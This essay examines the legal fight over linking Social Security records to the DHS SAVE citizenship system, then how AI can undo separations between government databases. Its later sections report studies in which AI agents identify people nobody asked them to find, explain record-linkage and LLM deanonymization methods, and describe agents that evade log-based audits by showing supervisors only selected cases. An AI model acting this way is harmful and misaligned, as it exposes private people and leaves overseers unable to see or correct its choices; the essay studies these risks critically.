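The Social Security file that the United States promised in 1937 to keep confidential now helps state officials check whether voters are citizens. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected the file to SAVE, its system for checking citizenship. A federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the connection was unlawful, but on 25 September the Supreme Court let the government use it while the case continues. American law had kept the records of DHS and the Social Security Administration apart by statute, but both agencies answered to the president. SAVE is therefore a good test of how well a statute can restrain agencies under the same executive.

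### The statutes

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record without that person's written consent, even to another agency. The most important exception is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish a notice describing the use at least thirty days before the use begins, invite comments and inform Congress.

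Much depends on what "compatible" means. The purposes are clearly compatible when the Social Security Administration (SSA) sends a pensioner's bank details to the Treasury so that the Treasury can pay her. Judges have disagreed about harder cases. Some courts require a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the old purpose and the new one. In 1993 two appeals judges thought it was enough if the new use did not conflict with the old one, a test that few uses would fail. The agency that wants to share the data also writes the notice, so it is the first to decide whether the purposes are compatible.

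In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching. Agencies need a written agreement before they compare files, and the recipient may not pass the records on unless the law or the matching itself requires it. The 1988 act states that it does not authorise a national data bank or the direct linking of agencies' computer systems, but it does not forbid them either. The matching rules mainly cover checks on federal benefits and payroll, so a check on voters may fall outside them.

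Social Security and tax records have secrecy laws of their own.

| Law | What it protects | Main way through |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act (1974) | Records that agencies look up by name or number | A published routine use |
| Matching rules (1988) | Files that agencies compare by computer | A written agreement |
| Social Security secrecy laws (1939 and 1990) | SSA's files, and Social Security numbers held under laws passed since October 1990 | SSA's own regulations, or an older law |
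| Tax secrecy law (1976) | Tax returns and information from them | An exception in the tax code |

The tax law came partly from an early success of the Privacy Act, which left Congress to decide how an agency could use its data. A commission that Congress had set up found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was disclosing names, addresses and Social Security numbers to find people who had not filed returns. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts that the Privacy Act appeared to restrict this, so the commission asked Congress to permit it in certain circumstances, and Congress did so in 1976.

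But nothing compels a president to take that route. The Senate's original privacy bill would have created a federal privacy board, but Congress created only the study commission. Enforcement therefore depends on the agencies' own lawyers, congressional oversight and people who sue.

### The orders of March 2025

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an order on "information silos", with the stated aim of stopping waste and fraud. It required agency heads to give officials chosen by the president or the agency heads full and prompt access to all unclassified records, and to remove internal guidance that impeded sharing. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it cannot repeal the Privacy Act. But an official who wants to refuse a request can no longer rely on her agency's policy and has to persuade her own superior that a statute forbids the transfer.

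Five days later Trump signed an order on elections. It directed DHS to give state and local officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship, and SSA to open its databases to those officials. Courts have since blocked several parts of the order, but DHS and SSA carried out its data provisions within two months.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was meanwhile gaining access to databases at several agencies, including the Social Security Administration (SSA). Unions and other groups sued, and a judge in Maryland restricted DOGE's access to Social Security records. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June 2025 while the case continued.

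Much of the argument in the DOGE cases was about whether anyone had suffered an injury that a court could recognise. In a case about other agencies, a panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2025 that the plaintiffs probably could not sue because they had not claimed that anyone had looked at their rows in a database. Under that rule, people would have needed the government's access logs before they could sue. The full Fourth Circuit rejected the panel's reasoning in 2026 and compared the disclosure of Social Security data to an intrusion into someone's private affairs, which injures people whether or not they know about it.

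A stricter secrecy law protected tax records, and it was somewhat more effective. In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS agreed on a procedure for giving taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The tax code allows this for certain criminal investigations if the requesting agency supplies the person's name and address and identifies the investigation. ICE requested addresses for about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied them for about 47,000. A federal judge in Washington suspended the sharing that November after finding that it probably broke the secrecy law.

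In 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against a separate challenge to the agreement. It held that the agreement only explained how to make disclosures the statute already authorised. The two rulings are consistent, since a lawful procedure can still produce an unlawful transfer. But ICE had already received 47,000 people's addresses, and a court can't undo what officials learned by reading them.

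### What changed in SAVE

SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) grew out of a 1986 law and let agencies check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for benefits. States have also used it to check voters since 2005. Until 2025, officials looked up one person at a time, normally by immigration number. Most people born in the United States have no such number, so officials usually could not use SAVE to check them.

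DHS and SSA signed an agreement to overhaul the system on 15 May 2025 and launched the new version a week later. The new version covers citizens by birth because it searches SSA's master file of everyone with a Social Security number. Officials can search by the full number or its last four digits, and can upload a list of people instead of entering them one by one.

The last change removed the limit that staff time had placed on the number of checks, though nobody had designed that limit as a safeguard. States made about 60 million voter checks between January 2025 and April 2026. At a minute each, those checks would have taken one clerk about 500 working years. SAVE processed about 25 million queries of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year and 200 million in the next, according to the dissent in the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

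### One query, from a state and back

A hypothetical nurse got her Social Security number as a foreign worker, became a citizen ten years later and registered to vote. Her state decides to check its whole voter roll.

1. An election official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number, adds the reason for the check, and uploads it to SAVE.
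2. SAVE automatically sends the nurse's details to SSA, which looks for her in the master file.
3. SSA tells DHS whether the number, name and date of birth match. It also sends a citizenship code, her state or country of birth, whether she is alive, and her immigration number if it has one. If the state supplied only four digits of her Social Security number, SSA sends DHS all nine.
4. SSA's code still lists the nurse as a foreign worker. If an immigration number is available, SAVE searches other federal systems, and DHS staff may look further. If not, the automatic search ends.
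5. SAVE reports to the state that she is a citizen, gives another status, or asks for more information, such as an immigration number that election offices seldom have.
6. If the answer is anything but "citizen", the state's agreement with DHS tells it to contact her for proof.

The formal division of labour looks sensible. The state holds the voter roll, SSA holds the citizenship code, and only the state can cancel a registration. The state also learns fairly little, as it would from a yes-or-no answer.

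DHS learns more than the state does. It receives the full number and the details from SSA, and keeps a case on each person for ten years. Because the upload gives the reason for the check, a case can also show that the person is on a state's voter roll. The system was built to answer states' questions, but it now also stores new records about citizens who may never have dealt with DHS. The administration is already using it in a project to compile lists of the adult citizens in each state, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

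### Citizens with the wrong code

SSA has asked applicants about citizenship since the 1970s, to decide who may work and claim benefits. People who later become citizens don't have to tell SSA until they need a new card or claim a benefit. SSA therefore describes its citizenship data as accurate for its own programs but possibly out of date for other uses. The data became a problem when election offices started to rely on it.

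DHS's internal privacy reviews in July and September 2025 warned that flaws in SSA's citizenship data "could cause incomplete or false results". The reviews also recorded that the new SAVE did not comply with the Privacy Act, but the system remained in use.

Four naturalised citizens in Texas whom SAVE had failed to identify as citizens gave sworn statements in the lawsuit. Two kept their registrations by sending proof of citizenship. Texas cancelled the registrations of the other two, who were still off the rolls when they made their statements. One of them had not known about the cancellation. Texas had also announced that it would refer apparent noncitizens who had voted to its attorney general for investigation, so a wrong code could expose a citizen to a criminal inquiry. A citizen in Virginia tried and failed to correct her SSA record before the November 2025 elections.

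The government told the Supreme Court that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens. It argued that only a tiny share of the electorate had outdated records, that those people could correct them, and that no state removed anyone based on a SAVE response alone.

But the error rate among the people flagged matters more to them than the error rate among all voters. An investigation in Travis County, Texas, found that a quarter of the people SAVE had matched as noncitizens had already proved their citizenship. If that share held for all 28,635, about 7,200 of them would be citizens. One county is a poor basis for a national estimate, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The count of people flagged is also a poor measure of illegal registration, because it includes citizens like the four in Texas.

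DHS often holds the record that would clear these citizens, because one of its agencies handles naturalisation. But SAVE can't find that record without an immigration number to search with. Some citizens get a letter because the two agencies' files are poorly linked. A better link would help them, but it would also give DHS an even fuller record of everyone the states check.

### The ruling of June 2026

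The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. In November, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused their request for an emergency halt because they had not shown that they faced irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through the system, and Texas cancelled registrations. By June 2026 the plaintiffs could show such harm, but only because the refusal had allowed it to happen.

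On 22 June Sooknanan set aside the new SAVE. The government had not disputed that the link, taken by itself, breached the Social Security secrecy law of 1990. It argued that the plaintiffs had no right to sue under that law and that immigration statutes authorised the link anyway.

On the Privacy Act, the government argued that SSA issues Social Security numbers and so had not "collected" them, and that agencies had long used the number to identify people. Sooknanan replied that an application for a number also contains a name, a date of birth and other details, which SSA does collect. She added that wide use of the number did not show why people gave SSA their information. They gave it so that they could work and qualify for benefits, and she found no connection between that purpose and a state's check on its voters.

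She also found that the agencies had ignored the notice procedure. DHS had published at least eight notices about SAVE since 2001, but it launched the largest change in the system's history without one. It didn't publish a notice until 31 October 2025, more than five months later and after the lawsuit had begun. SSA followed on 12 November. DHS invited comments until 1 December, the day the new uses were to take effect, so it's hard to believe that any comment could have changed the outcome.

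The government's main defence was Section 1373 of the immigration code, a 1996 provision that requires DHS to answer when a federal, state or local agency asks about someone's citizenship or immigration status for a lawful purpose. Under the same section, no government body or official may restrict anyone from exchanging such information with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law". The government read this as a decision by Congress to override secrecy laws.

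Sooknanan read section 1373 more narrowly. She held that it stops officials from obstructing an exchange but does not authorise one that another statute forbids. She cited a 1999 Justice Department opinion that reached much the same conclusion about confidential census records. She also noted that the 1996 law set up a pilot program for checking whether employees may work, in which SSA could confirm or not confirm a name and number but release nothing else. Congress would hardly have written those limits if another section of the same law had let SSA send DHS any information it chose.

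### Florida and the appeals court

Florida and other states had sued DHS in late 2024, before Trump returned to office, complaining that the old SAVE was too limited for DHS to meet its duty to answer them. DHS settled in November 2025, while the League's case was under way, and promised to let the states search by Social Security number and make bulk uploads. A federal judge in northern Florida approved the agreement in December.

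DHS switched off the new functions after Sooknanan's ruling. The states went back to the Florida court, which on 7 July 2026 ordered DHS to restore the functions for the four states in that case. DHS then faced one order forbidding the system and another requiring part of it. The states had a real complaint, and had raised it under a different president. But the settlement let the executive turn its own policy into a court-approved obligation, in a case where nobody was arguing for the voters. The League had to join the Florida case afterwards to appeal.

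On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend Sooknanan's ruling during the appeal. Much of the majority's opinion concerned a mistake by the government's lawyers, who had not argued that the link complied with the 1990 secrecy law until after they lost. Sooknanan had invited them to file a motion so that she could consider the point properly, but they went straight to the appeals court.

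The majority was not convinced by the two late arguments either. The first was that the 1990 law covers only numbers held under laws passed since October of that year, while SSA has issued numbers since the 1930s. The judges replied that SSA keeps adding entries to its records, often because later laws require it, and that the government had not shown which entries SAVE uses. The second was that SAVE discloses only a person's citizenship. The majority replied that SSA plainly discloses a number when a state supplies four digits and SSA sends DHS all nine.

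Judge Gregory Katsas made the best case for the government's position in his dissent. Congress passed the 1990 secrecy law together with provisions that gave other agencies, such as the Department of Agriculture, new authority to collect Social Security numbers. Katsas thought it natural that the law covered those new collections and not SSA's own core file, which rests on statutes from 1935 and 1972. The state gets back only a fact about a person it has already identified.

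He found no breach of the Privacy Act because, in his view, SSA and SAVE both use the data to establish eligibility. SSA uses it to determine who may work or receive benefits, and SAVE uses it to determine who may receive benefits or vote. He also thought the late notices had cured the procedural fault, because the public had had thirty days to comment by the time of the ruling. He objected to making the states suffer for the federal lawyers' mistakes when federal law requires the states to keep accurate voter rolls.

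Katsas's reading of the 1990 law is persuasive because it explains the odd date in the statute. His reading of "compatible" is harder to accept. Nearly everything a government does with personal records involves checking whether somebody is eligible for something, so a purpose that broad would allow almost any transfer. The Privacy Act would then require little more than a notice, which in his view could come after the launch.

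### The Supreme Court's opinion

Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's ruling, with three justices dissenting. In its unsigned opinion, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Court accepted that the League could probably sue, because at least one member would have had to take extra steps to prove her citizenship. But it found that the claims would probably fail.

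The majority reasoned that if Congress, in section 1373, forbade officials to restrict the flow of citizenship information to DHS, it must have meant DHS to be able to request and receive it. Otherwise an SSA official would break the Privacy Act by sending the data and section 1373 by withholding it. The majority thought Congress probably did not want to put officials in that position, and concluded that section 1373 "likely supersedes restrictions on disclosure elsewhere in the Code".

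Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that Section 1373 bars entities and officials from restricting the exchange, but that when a secrecy law forbids a disclosure, the law itself restricts it. The majority called this distinction between a law and the officials who apply it illusory, since a secrecy law has an effect only when someone invokes it.

Sooknanan's approach avoids the official's dilemma more simply. If section 1373 stops officials only from inventing obstacles of their own, an SSA official can obey both laws by following the Privacy Act, and every statute still has an effect. The majority takes the words Congress chose, "notwithstanding any other provision", at face value, which is also a reasonable way to read a law.

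The justices also disagreed about harm. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, and the midterms were less than six weeks away. The government had earlier cited this ban to argue that the plaintiffs faced no immediate danger. It now argued that states could at least use SAVE to check individual voters, which the ban allows, and the majority agreed that the ruling was hindering this. Jackson objected that the majority had weighed only the government's side. *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database* (Stella, 2026), a report for a news site critical of the administration, quotes her as writing that the harm of "burdening or disenfranchising even a few lawful voters" was greater.

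The opinion is a prediction about the appeal, not a final decision. But under its reasoning, which extends far beyond voter rolls, no federal custodian may cite a secrecy law to refuse DHS information about citizenship or immigration status. That could include census answers, although the Justice Department thought in 1999 that section 1373 did not clearly allow their disclosure. The reasoning less clearly covers everything SSA sends, because a nine-digit Social Security number helps establish whether someone is a citizen but isn't itself information about citizenship.

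### What the barriers achieved

| Date | Event | Days since launch | New SAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Trump signs the elections order | | Not yet built |
| 22 May 2025 | DHS launches the new version | 0 | Running |
| 31 October 2025 | DHS publishes its notice | 162 | Running |
| 17 November 2025 | Sooknanan refuses an emergency halt | 179 | Running |
| 22 June 2026 | Sooknanan sets the system aside | 396 | Off |
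| 25 September 2026 | The Supreme Court suspends her ruling | 491 | Allowed again |

The statutes did not prevent the merger. The launch came 58 days after the order, and nothing suggests that the Privacy Act delayed it, since the agencies skipped the notice the Act requires. The 1988 matching rules had even less effect. Sooknanan did not need to rule on the claims under them, because the other laws were enough for her decision.

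The ruling kept the new functions off for up to 95 days, but it came after states had already run some 60 million voter checks. Its timing may have made the pause more important, because it covered most of the summer before a national election. But for much of that time, states could not remove voters systematically anyway.

The statutes' clearest achievement was exposing how the system worked, because they let the plaintiffs sue and the government then had to hand over its internal records. The records revealed the path of a query, the ten-year case files, and the privacy reviews that had found the system out of compliance. Without those records, the voters in Texas would have known only that the state doubted their citizenship.

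The president, as common superior, could override almost everything inside the executive. SSA held the file and had kept it from DHS's bulk searches for decades, yet it signed the agreement 51 days after the order. DHS's privacy staff found the breach but could not stop it. In the simple model of separated holders, SSA's probability of complying was close to 1 once the order came from the president. The override rested on more than presidential power. In the Supreme Court's view, Congress had made it possible in 1996, so a supporter of the program can fairly say that the elected legislature made the choice.

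The holders outside the executive were harder for the president to overrule. One district judge blocked a program that the president wanted, and it resumed only after the Supreme Court intervened. The states were a separate, less noticed check. DHS can't cancel a registration, and it gets a voter roll through SAVE only if a state uploads it. Only about half the states use SAVE to check voters. In January 2026 a federal judge in California also rejected a Justice Department lawsuit demanding that state's full voter list. A state that declines to upload its roll protects its own voters even if every federal barrier has fallen, but voters in states that want to take part don't have this protection.

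### Changing the law

Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts began collecting proposals to modernise the Privacy Act in March 2025, and Senator Ron Wyden and several colleagues introduced a bill to tighten the Act's limits on disclosing and matching records.

The most useful change would be a short provision stating that section 1373 does not override the Privacy Act or the Social Security and tax secrecy laws. If Congress made the Privacy Act stricter but left section 1373 unchanged, section 1373 might override it again, however carefully Congress defined a routine use.

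Congress could also strengthen the notice requirement by barring any use of the data against a person until thirty days after a proper notice. At present, an agency that skips the notice can run a system for a year before a court stops it, then argue that a late notice has fixed the violation. Had the thirty-day rule been in place in the summer of 2025, a state could not lawfully have cancelled a registration based on the new SAVE, and states would have had their own reason to ask whether DHS had followed the rules.

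People also need a clear right to ask a court to stop a disclosure. The Privacy Act mainly offers damages and the correction of records. Sooknanan allowed the plaintiffs to seek other remedies under the general law on challenging agencies, over the government's objection. Congress could settle the question with a one-sentence law.

A narrower technical design would keep most of the benefit states want. As in the 1996 employment program, SSA could answer only "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and DHS could delete each query after passing on the answer. States could still check their rolls, and DHS would not accumulate full numbers and birthplaces for tens of millions of citizens. SSA's citizenship codes could still be outdated, so the law would also have to forbid states from treating "not confirmed" as evidence that someone is not a citizen.

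An independent body that had to approve each new link, like Belgium's committee, would directly address the problem of agencies answering to the same superior. It would be the hardest of these reforms to achieve in the United States, because presidents claim the power to dismiss the heads of executive agencies, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has upheld that claim for several bodies that Congress had tried to protect. Congress could instead require its own approval for any link that covers most of the population. This would be slow and would sometimes block a sensible use of data, but it would have required a public vote in Congress on the new SAVE before the first state uploaded its voter roll.

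## How AI works across separated systems

The statutes in the SAVE dispute control transfers of records between agencies. AI can undo a separation without any change to the statutes or organisation charts. A program can match records that share no ID number, an agent can log in to several systems on one official's behalf, and offices that never exchange files can rely on the same supplier's model.

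### Matching records without a common number

Two files with sector-specific identifiers usually share other details about the same person, such as a date of birth. Statisticians learned to match records using such details long before modern AI. The standard method dates from 1969, according to the scholarly review *(Almost) all of entity resolution*. It compares records in pairs and classifies each pair as a link, a possible link or a non-link.

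Each field that agrees counts as evidence that two records belong to the same person. Let m be the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to the same person, and u the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. An agreement adds log₂(m/u) bits of evidence, and each bit doubles the odds of a true match. *The Fellegi-Sunter model* sets out this formula for users of Splink, free software for linking records from the British Ministry of Justice.

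Suppose a health service releases a file without names, and another office wants to match it with a register of 67 million people. The file and the register both list each person's date of birth, sex and district, and there are 3,000 districts. For simplicity, assume that there are no typing errors, so m is 1, and that the population is spread evenly across the districts and 84 years of birth dates.

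| Field that agrees | Chance of agreement between strangers (u) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 1 in 30,700 | 14.9 bits |
| District | 1 in 3,000 | 11.6 bits |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| All three | 1 in 184 million | 27.5 bits |

Singling out one person among 67 million takes 26 bits, because 2²⁶ is about 67 million. The three fields provide 1.5 bits more, so the odds that a matching entry belongs to the right person are about 2.8 to 1, and roughly one match in four would be wrong. If the register is complete, the office can see when several people fit and leave those cases open, but if it has gaps, the only match may be the wrong person.

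Adding one more field is enough to settle most cases. If both files give the same month for the person's last job change, and any month in the past ten years is equally likely, the match adds 6.9 bits and raises the odds to more than 300 to 1. Matching also works when the data contain some errors. If typing errors make the date of birth differ in 2 percent of true pairs, a disagreement subtracts about 5.6 bits, which agreement on other fields can outweigh.

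Adding up the bits is correct only if the fields are independent. In a district full of students born within the same four years, a date of birth has only about 1,500 likely values and adds 10.5 bits instead of 14.9, so the three fields fall short of 26 bits. According to the online guide *Maths of Fellegi Sunter*, fields are rarely independent, but linkage models work quite well anyway.

Governments already link records in this way. The British Ministry of Justice built the Splink software to match people across courts, prisons and probation, which hold about 66 million records in six systems. According to the ministry's *Splink Master Record*, court staff use Splink to find a defendant's probation records, and a pilot in Essex uses it to find the police numbers of people on probation so that the police can report new arrests every day. Analysts used to wait up to a year for linked data,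 and now they get it weekly.

The ministry is also testing a Core Person Record, which would give each person one identifier across all three services, so linkage can create a universal identifier where none existed. The ministry believes that Splink makes fewer errors than earlier methods, and staff can correct a wrong link by hand. But nobody can measure the error rate exactly, because a human checker can't always tell whether two records belong to the same person. Splink has no complaints procedure of its own, on the grounds that it doesn't make decisions about people, but a wrong link could still put another person's probation record in front of a judge.

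### Language models and text without names

The 1969 method needs fields that mean the same thing in both files. A caseworker's notes have no such fields, so until recently an investigator had to read them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this work. The test covered 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, web links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly named 226 users (67 percent), and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a million attempts would cost at most $4 million.

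In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised each account, and the program used the summaries to find the hundred most similar candidates. Other models then chose the most likely candidate and gave the match a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of the proposed matches were right, the program found 45.1 percent of the people. An older method that compared attributes such as city, employer and programming language found 0.1 percent.

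Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were probably easier to find than people trying to hide, because they had published the link themselves. The program did much worse at matching people's posts in Reddit's main film forum with their posts in smaller film forums. At the same 99 percent threshold, it found only 2.8 percent of them. It did much better with people who had written more. At a looser threshold of 90 percent, it found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

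Agents can also identify people when nobody has asked them to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two tables, one of them anonymous, in which exactly one person appeared in both. The user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 matched the person in 77 percent of these tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 13 percent. Instructing Claude to protect privacy cut its rate to 7 percent and made its answers only slightly worse. Each table had only ten rows, which makes a match far easier than in a real register.

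The same team repeated a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings. Given two slightly altered ratings and 1,000 viewing histories, GPT-5 found the right history 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 to 60.2 percent for a method designed for the task. Claude 4.5 found it 53.3 percent of the time, so general-purpose models don't always beat the older method. But anyone can use a general-purpose model for this by typing a request, while the older attack took an expert to build.

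Removing names from text gives limited protection. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how well 15 combinations of models and settings could identify the real people described in 822 artificially generated interviews. The five best combinations identified 47 to 48.3 percent of the subjects. Three models that anyone can download and run identified 15 to 28 percent without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Wen and Li then used standard software to mask the names and places in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3 percent of those interviews.

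Newer models were much better at this. On the same 143 interviews before masking, GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, succeeded 42.0 percent of the time with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, succeeded 95.1 percent of the time at its highest reasoning setting.

Wen and Li warn against reading these figures as the risk to an average person, because their subjects came from a Reddit forum where people announce who they are and invite questions. They also tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4 percent. They had no list of true identities to check against, so they may have missed some. Scientists in the same collection were easier to identify, because their work leads to published papers. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33, and the earlier study *Agentic LLMs as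 Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) identified six of 24.

A government could often identify people more successfully than these researchers, because it can compare a text with its own registers as well as the open web. A health office that releases detailed case notes under sector-specific codes should therefore expect other offices to be able to identify some of the patients. Yes-or-no answers give a model far less information for identifying people.

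### One agent with access to every layer

An AI agent usually works with somebody else's permissions. If a caseworker asks an agent to clear a backlog, the agent logs in through her account or one her office created for it, and it can open whatever that account can. Suppose the account can look people up in the population register, query the wage office and suspend payments. Three bodies granted those permissions at different times, each for a sensible reason, but none decided that a single program should have all three powers over every claimant.

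The caseworker always had this combination of permissions, but she was slow and might have refused a suspicious order. An AI agent can go through every claimant overnight, which gives whoever instructs it the same power a joined system would, even though each custodian still keeps its own records.

An office could give one agent the account that flags cases and a second agent the account that suspends payments. If the same manager instructs both agents, the division protects nobody, but software that enforces separation of duties may not detect the problem. China's agent-identity system wouldn't solve it either, since it establishes who owns an agent but not which permissions the agent may combine.

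The audit logs might look normal. The population register would show a lookup by the benefit office, the wage office would show a query about earnings, and the payment system would show a suspension from an authorised account. None of them would show why the agent picked this claimant. Ko and colleagues' experiment shows how much an agent can do between two log entries. An agent that matches a person while answering a business question may do nothing visible except open two files it had permission to open.

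Logs of the agent's work would help only if they cover more than its answers. When Wen and Li instructed their models to protect privacy, the models withheld the name in 989 of 1,716 attempts. In 37 percent of those cases, the name had already appeared in the search results. An auditor could have found this by reading the searches, but not from the final answers alone. But if a model recognises somebody from its training data, the logs may contain no search for that person.

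A subtler problem arises when the agent decides which cases people see. In *Towards Selection as Power* (2026), de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz of the Spanish bank Santander call one version of this cosmetic alignment. The system passes every check on its logs, explanations and individual actions, yet it steers the outcome by leaving options out. For example, an agent might find 5,000 claimants with discrepancies and show a supervisor only 50, all from one neighbourhood. The supervisor could correctly approve all 50 and never learn about the other 4,950. An auditor would need the full list and the rule the agent used to shorten it.

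The custodians could refuse to accept a standing login from an agent and instead require a separate credential for each case, issued by another body and valid for a day. The agent could then help with an open case but couldn't search the whole population for new ones. Requiring these credentials would slow down legitimate work.

### Proposals to divide powers among agents

Some designers want to build the separation into the agents' own working environment. The most ambitious proposal is AgentCity, which Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, designed for agents that belong to different owners and do business with one another. They worry that if agents plan, carry out and evaluate the same work, no human can see what went wrong. Their design divides those jobs:

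1. Agents debate and vote on the rules for a task. They write the rules as smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read.
2. Ordinary software carries out the task within those rules.
3. Humans judge disputes. Every agent has a registered owner, who receives its rewards and penalties.

Only the humans in charge of the system can amend its basic rules. The system also supplies "clerk" agents, which register members, run debates and turn decisions into code. Ruan and Zhang leave elections for clerks to later work. Until then, whoever supplies the clerks and can amend the basic rules has a good deal of power over everyone else. The design also assumes that most agent owners are reasonable, which would be a poor assumption if one ministry owned most of the agents.

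*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a related design for businesses. One branch sets the terms of a task, another does the work inside sealed hardware, and a third verifies the result before releasing it. Ruan illustrates how this would work with an international financial settlement. The design uses the blockchain and token of the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, so the foundation has a stake in the idea.

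*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes the AAM/5C model, which applies within a single organisation. One layer of software proposes an action, a second decides whether policy allows it, and a third issues a signed authorisation. A checkpoint verifies the signature before the action runs. If nobody steals the signing keys and no action can bypass the checkpoint, every action that runs has a valid authorisation. Whoever controls the policy can still authorise a bad action, as with other software that separates deciding from enforcing.

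| Design | How it divides the work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCity | Agents make rules, software acts, humans judge | A pre-registered experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents sharing resources |
| NetX design | Separate branches set, perform and verify a task | A worked example on paper |
| AAM/5C | Separate layers propose, decide, authorise and enforce | No empirical results, as Goujon states |
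| Santander design | Separates reasoning from choosing options and from acting | Tests in several financial scenarios |

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the Santander design against agents that tried to manipulate scores, thresholds and the order of options. The design kept the agents from determining the outcome outright, but some options still won more often than others. The tests excluded collusion between agents and corruption of the humans in charge, which are the main dangers when a government runs the system. In a more direct test, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that separating the roles around an agent stopped most harmful actions but also blocked some legitimate ones.

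These results are encouraging for an organisation that wants to catch its own faulty or hijacked agents. But a ministry could adopt any of the four designs and still control every branch, because it could run them all on its own servers and appoint the humans who judge disputes.

### One model behind many deciders

Offices with separate staff, records and budgets can still make the same mistake about the same person if they use the same model. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Suppose three offices each wrongly flag 5 percent of honest claimants. If their errors are independent, all three flag the same person in 125 of every million honest cases (0.05³). If they all run one model on the same data, all three flag the same person in 50,000 of every million.

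This matters most when one office is supposed to check another. A claimant who appeals to a tribunal expects a second opinion, but if the tribunal's staff rely on the same model that flagged her, they may repeat its original assessment.

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that a shared algorithm can make a group of employers worse at hiring, even if it is more accurate than the method any of them would use alone. Their result does not show how often this happens. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study also covered the screening of job applications, but not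 government decisions.

Buying from a second supplier may add less independence than a government expects. A tribunal would get a better check from evidence the model never used, such as payslips or a conversation with the claimant.

A shared model also has advantages. It treats similar people alike wherever they apply, and the supplier can fix a fault for every office at once. But an update could also introduce a fault everywhere at once, or apply a policy change to offices that never agreed to it. The supplier can't give orders to the officials, but it can change what they see and which option their software recommends. If they usually accept the recommendation, the supplier's power begins to resemble that of a common superior.

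### Immigration enforcement software

US immigration enforcement shows how one supplier's software can span all three layers. Palantir has worked with the immigration agency ICE since 2014. In April 2025 it won a contract worth almost $30 million to develop ImmigrationOS, whose purposes include "targeting and enforcement prioritization", according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*.

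Another Palantir tool, ELITE, helps officers find people. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) summarises what the news site 404 Media found in internal ICE documents. ELITE can map possible deportation targets, compile a dossier on each and score how likely the person is to live at a given address. It draws on government databases, commercial data brokers and the open internet. In the terms used here, it locates a person, assembles the records and helps an officer choose where to go.

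DHS describes ELITE much more narrowly, as a source of "normalized address data", meaning addresses in a consistent format. It says officers are not supposed to use ELITE as a "principal basis" for legally significant decisions. By that description, ELITE is not a "high impact" AI system, so it is exempt from the stricter standards and oversight for such systems. Palantir has long said that it supplies software and doesn't own its customers' data or decide how they use it. It also argues that detailed permissions and audit logs make misuse easier to prevent and detect.

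Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point to later reporting and sworn testimony by officers that ICE has used ELITE to find "target rich" areas as well as individuals. Both accounts could be true. An officer might use the map to pick a street, question someone there and then arrest him because of what he says. The arrest report would cite his answers, and ELITE would not be the legal basis for any decision, even though the map had determined whom the officer questioned. A rule that covers only the final decision would not cover the kind of selection that de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz worry about.

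Palantir is right that permissions and logs can restrain individual officers, but they do so only if the agency uses them properly. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that new ICE employees got into restricted data before they had passed background checks. Loftus also reports that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE. ICE was responsible for giving the new employees access, and the episode doesn't show that the software's controls were faulty.

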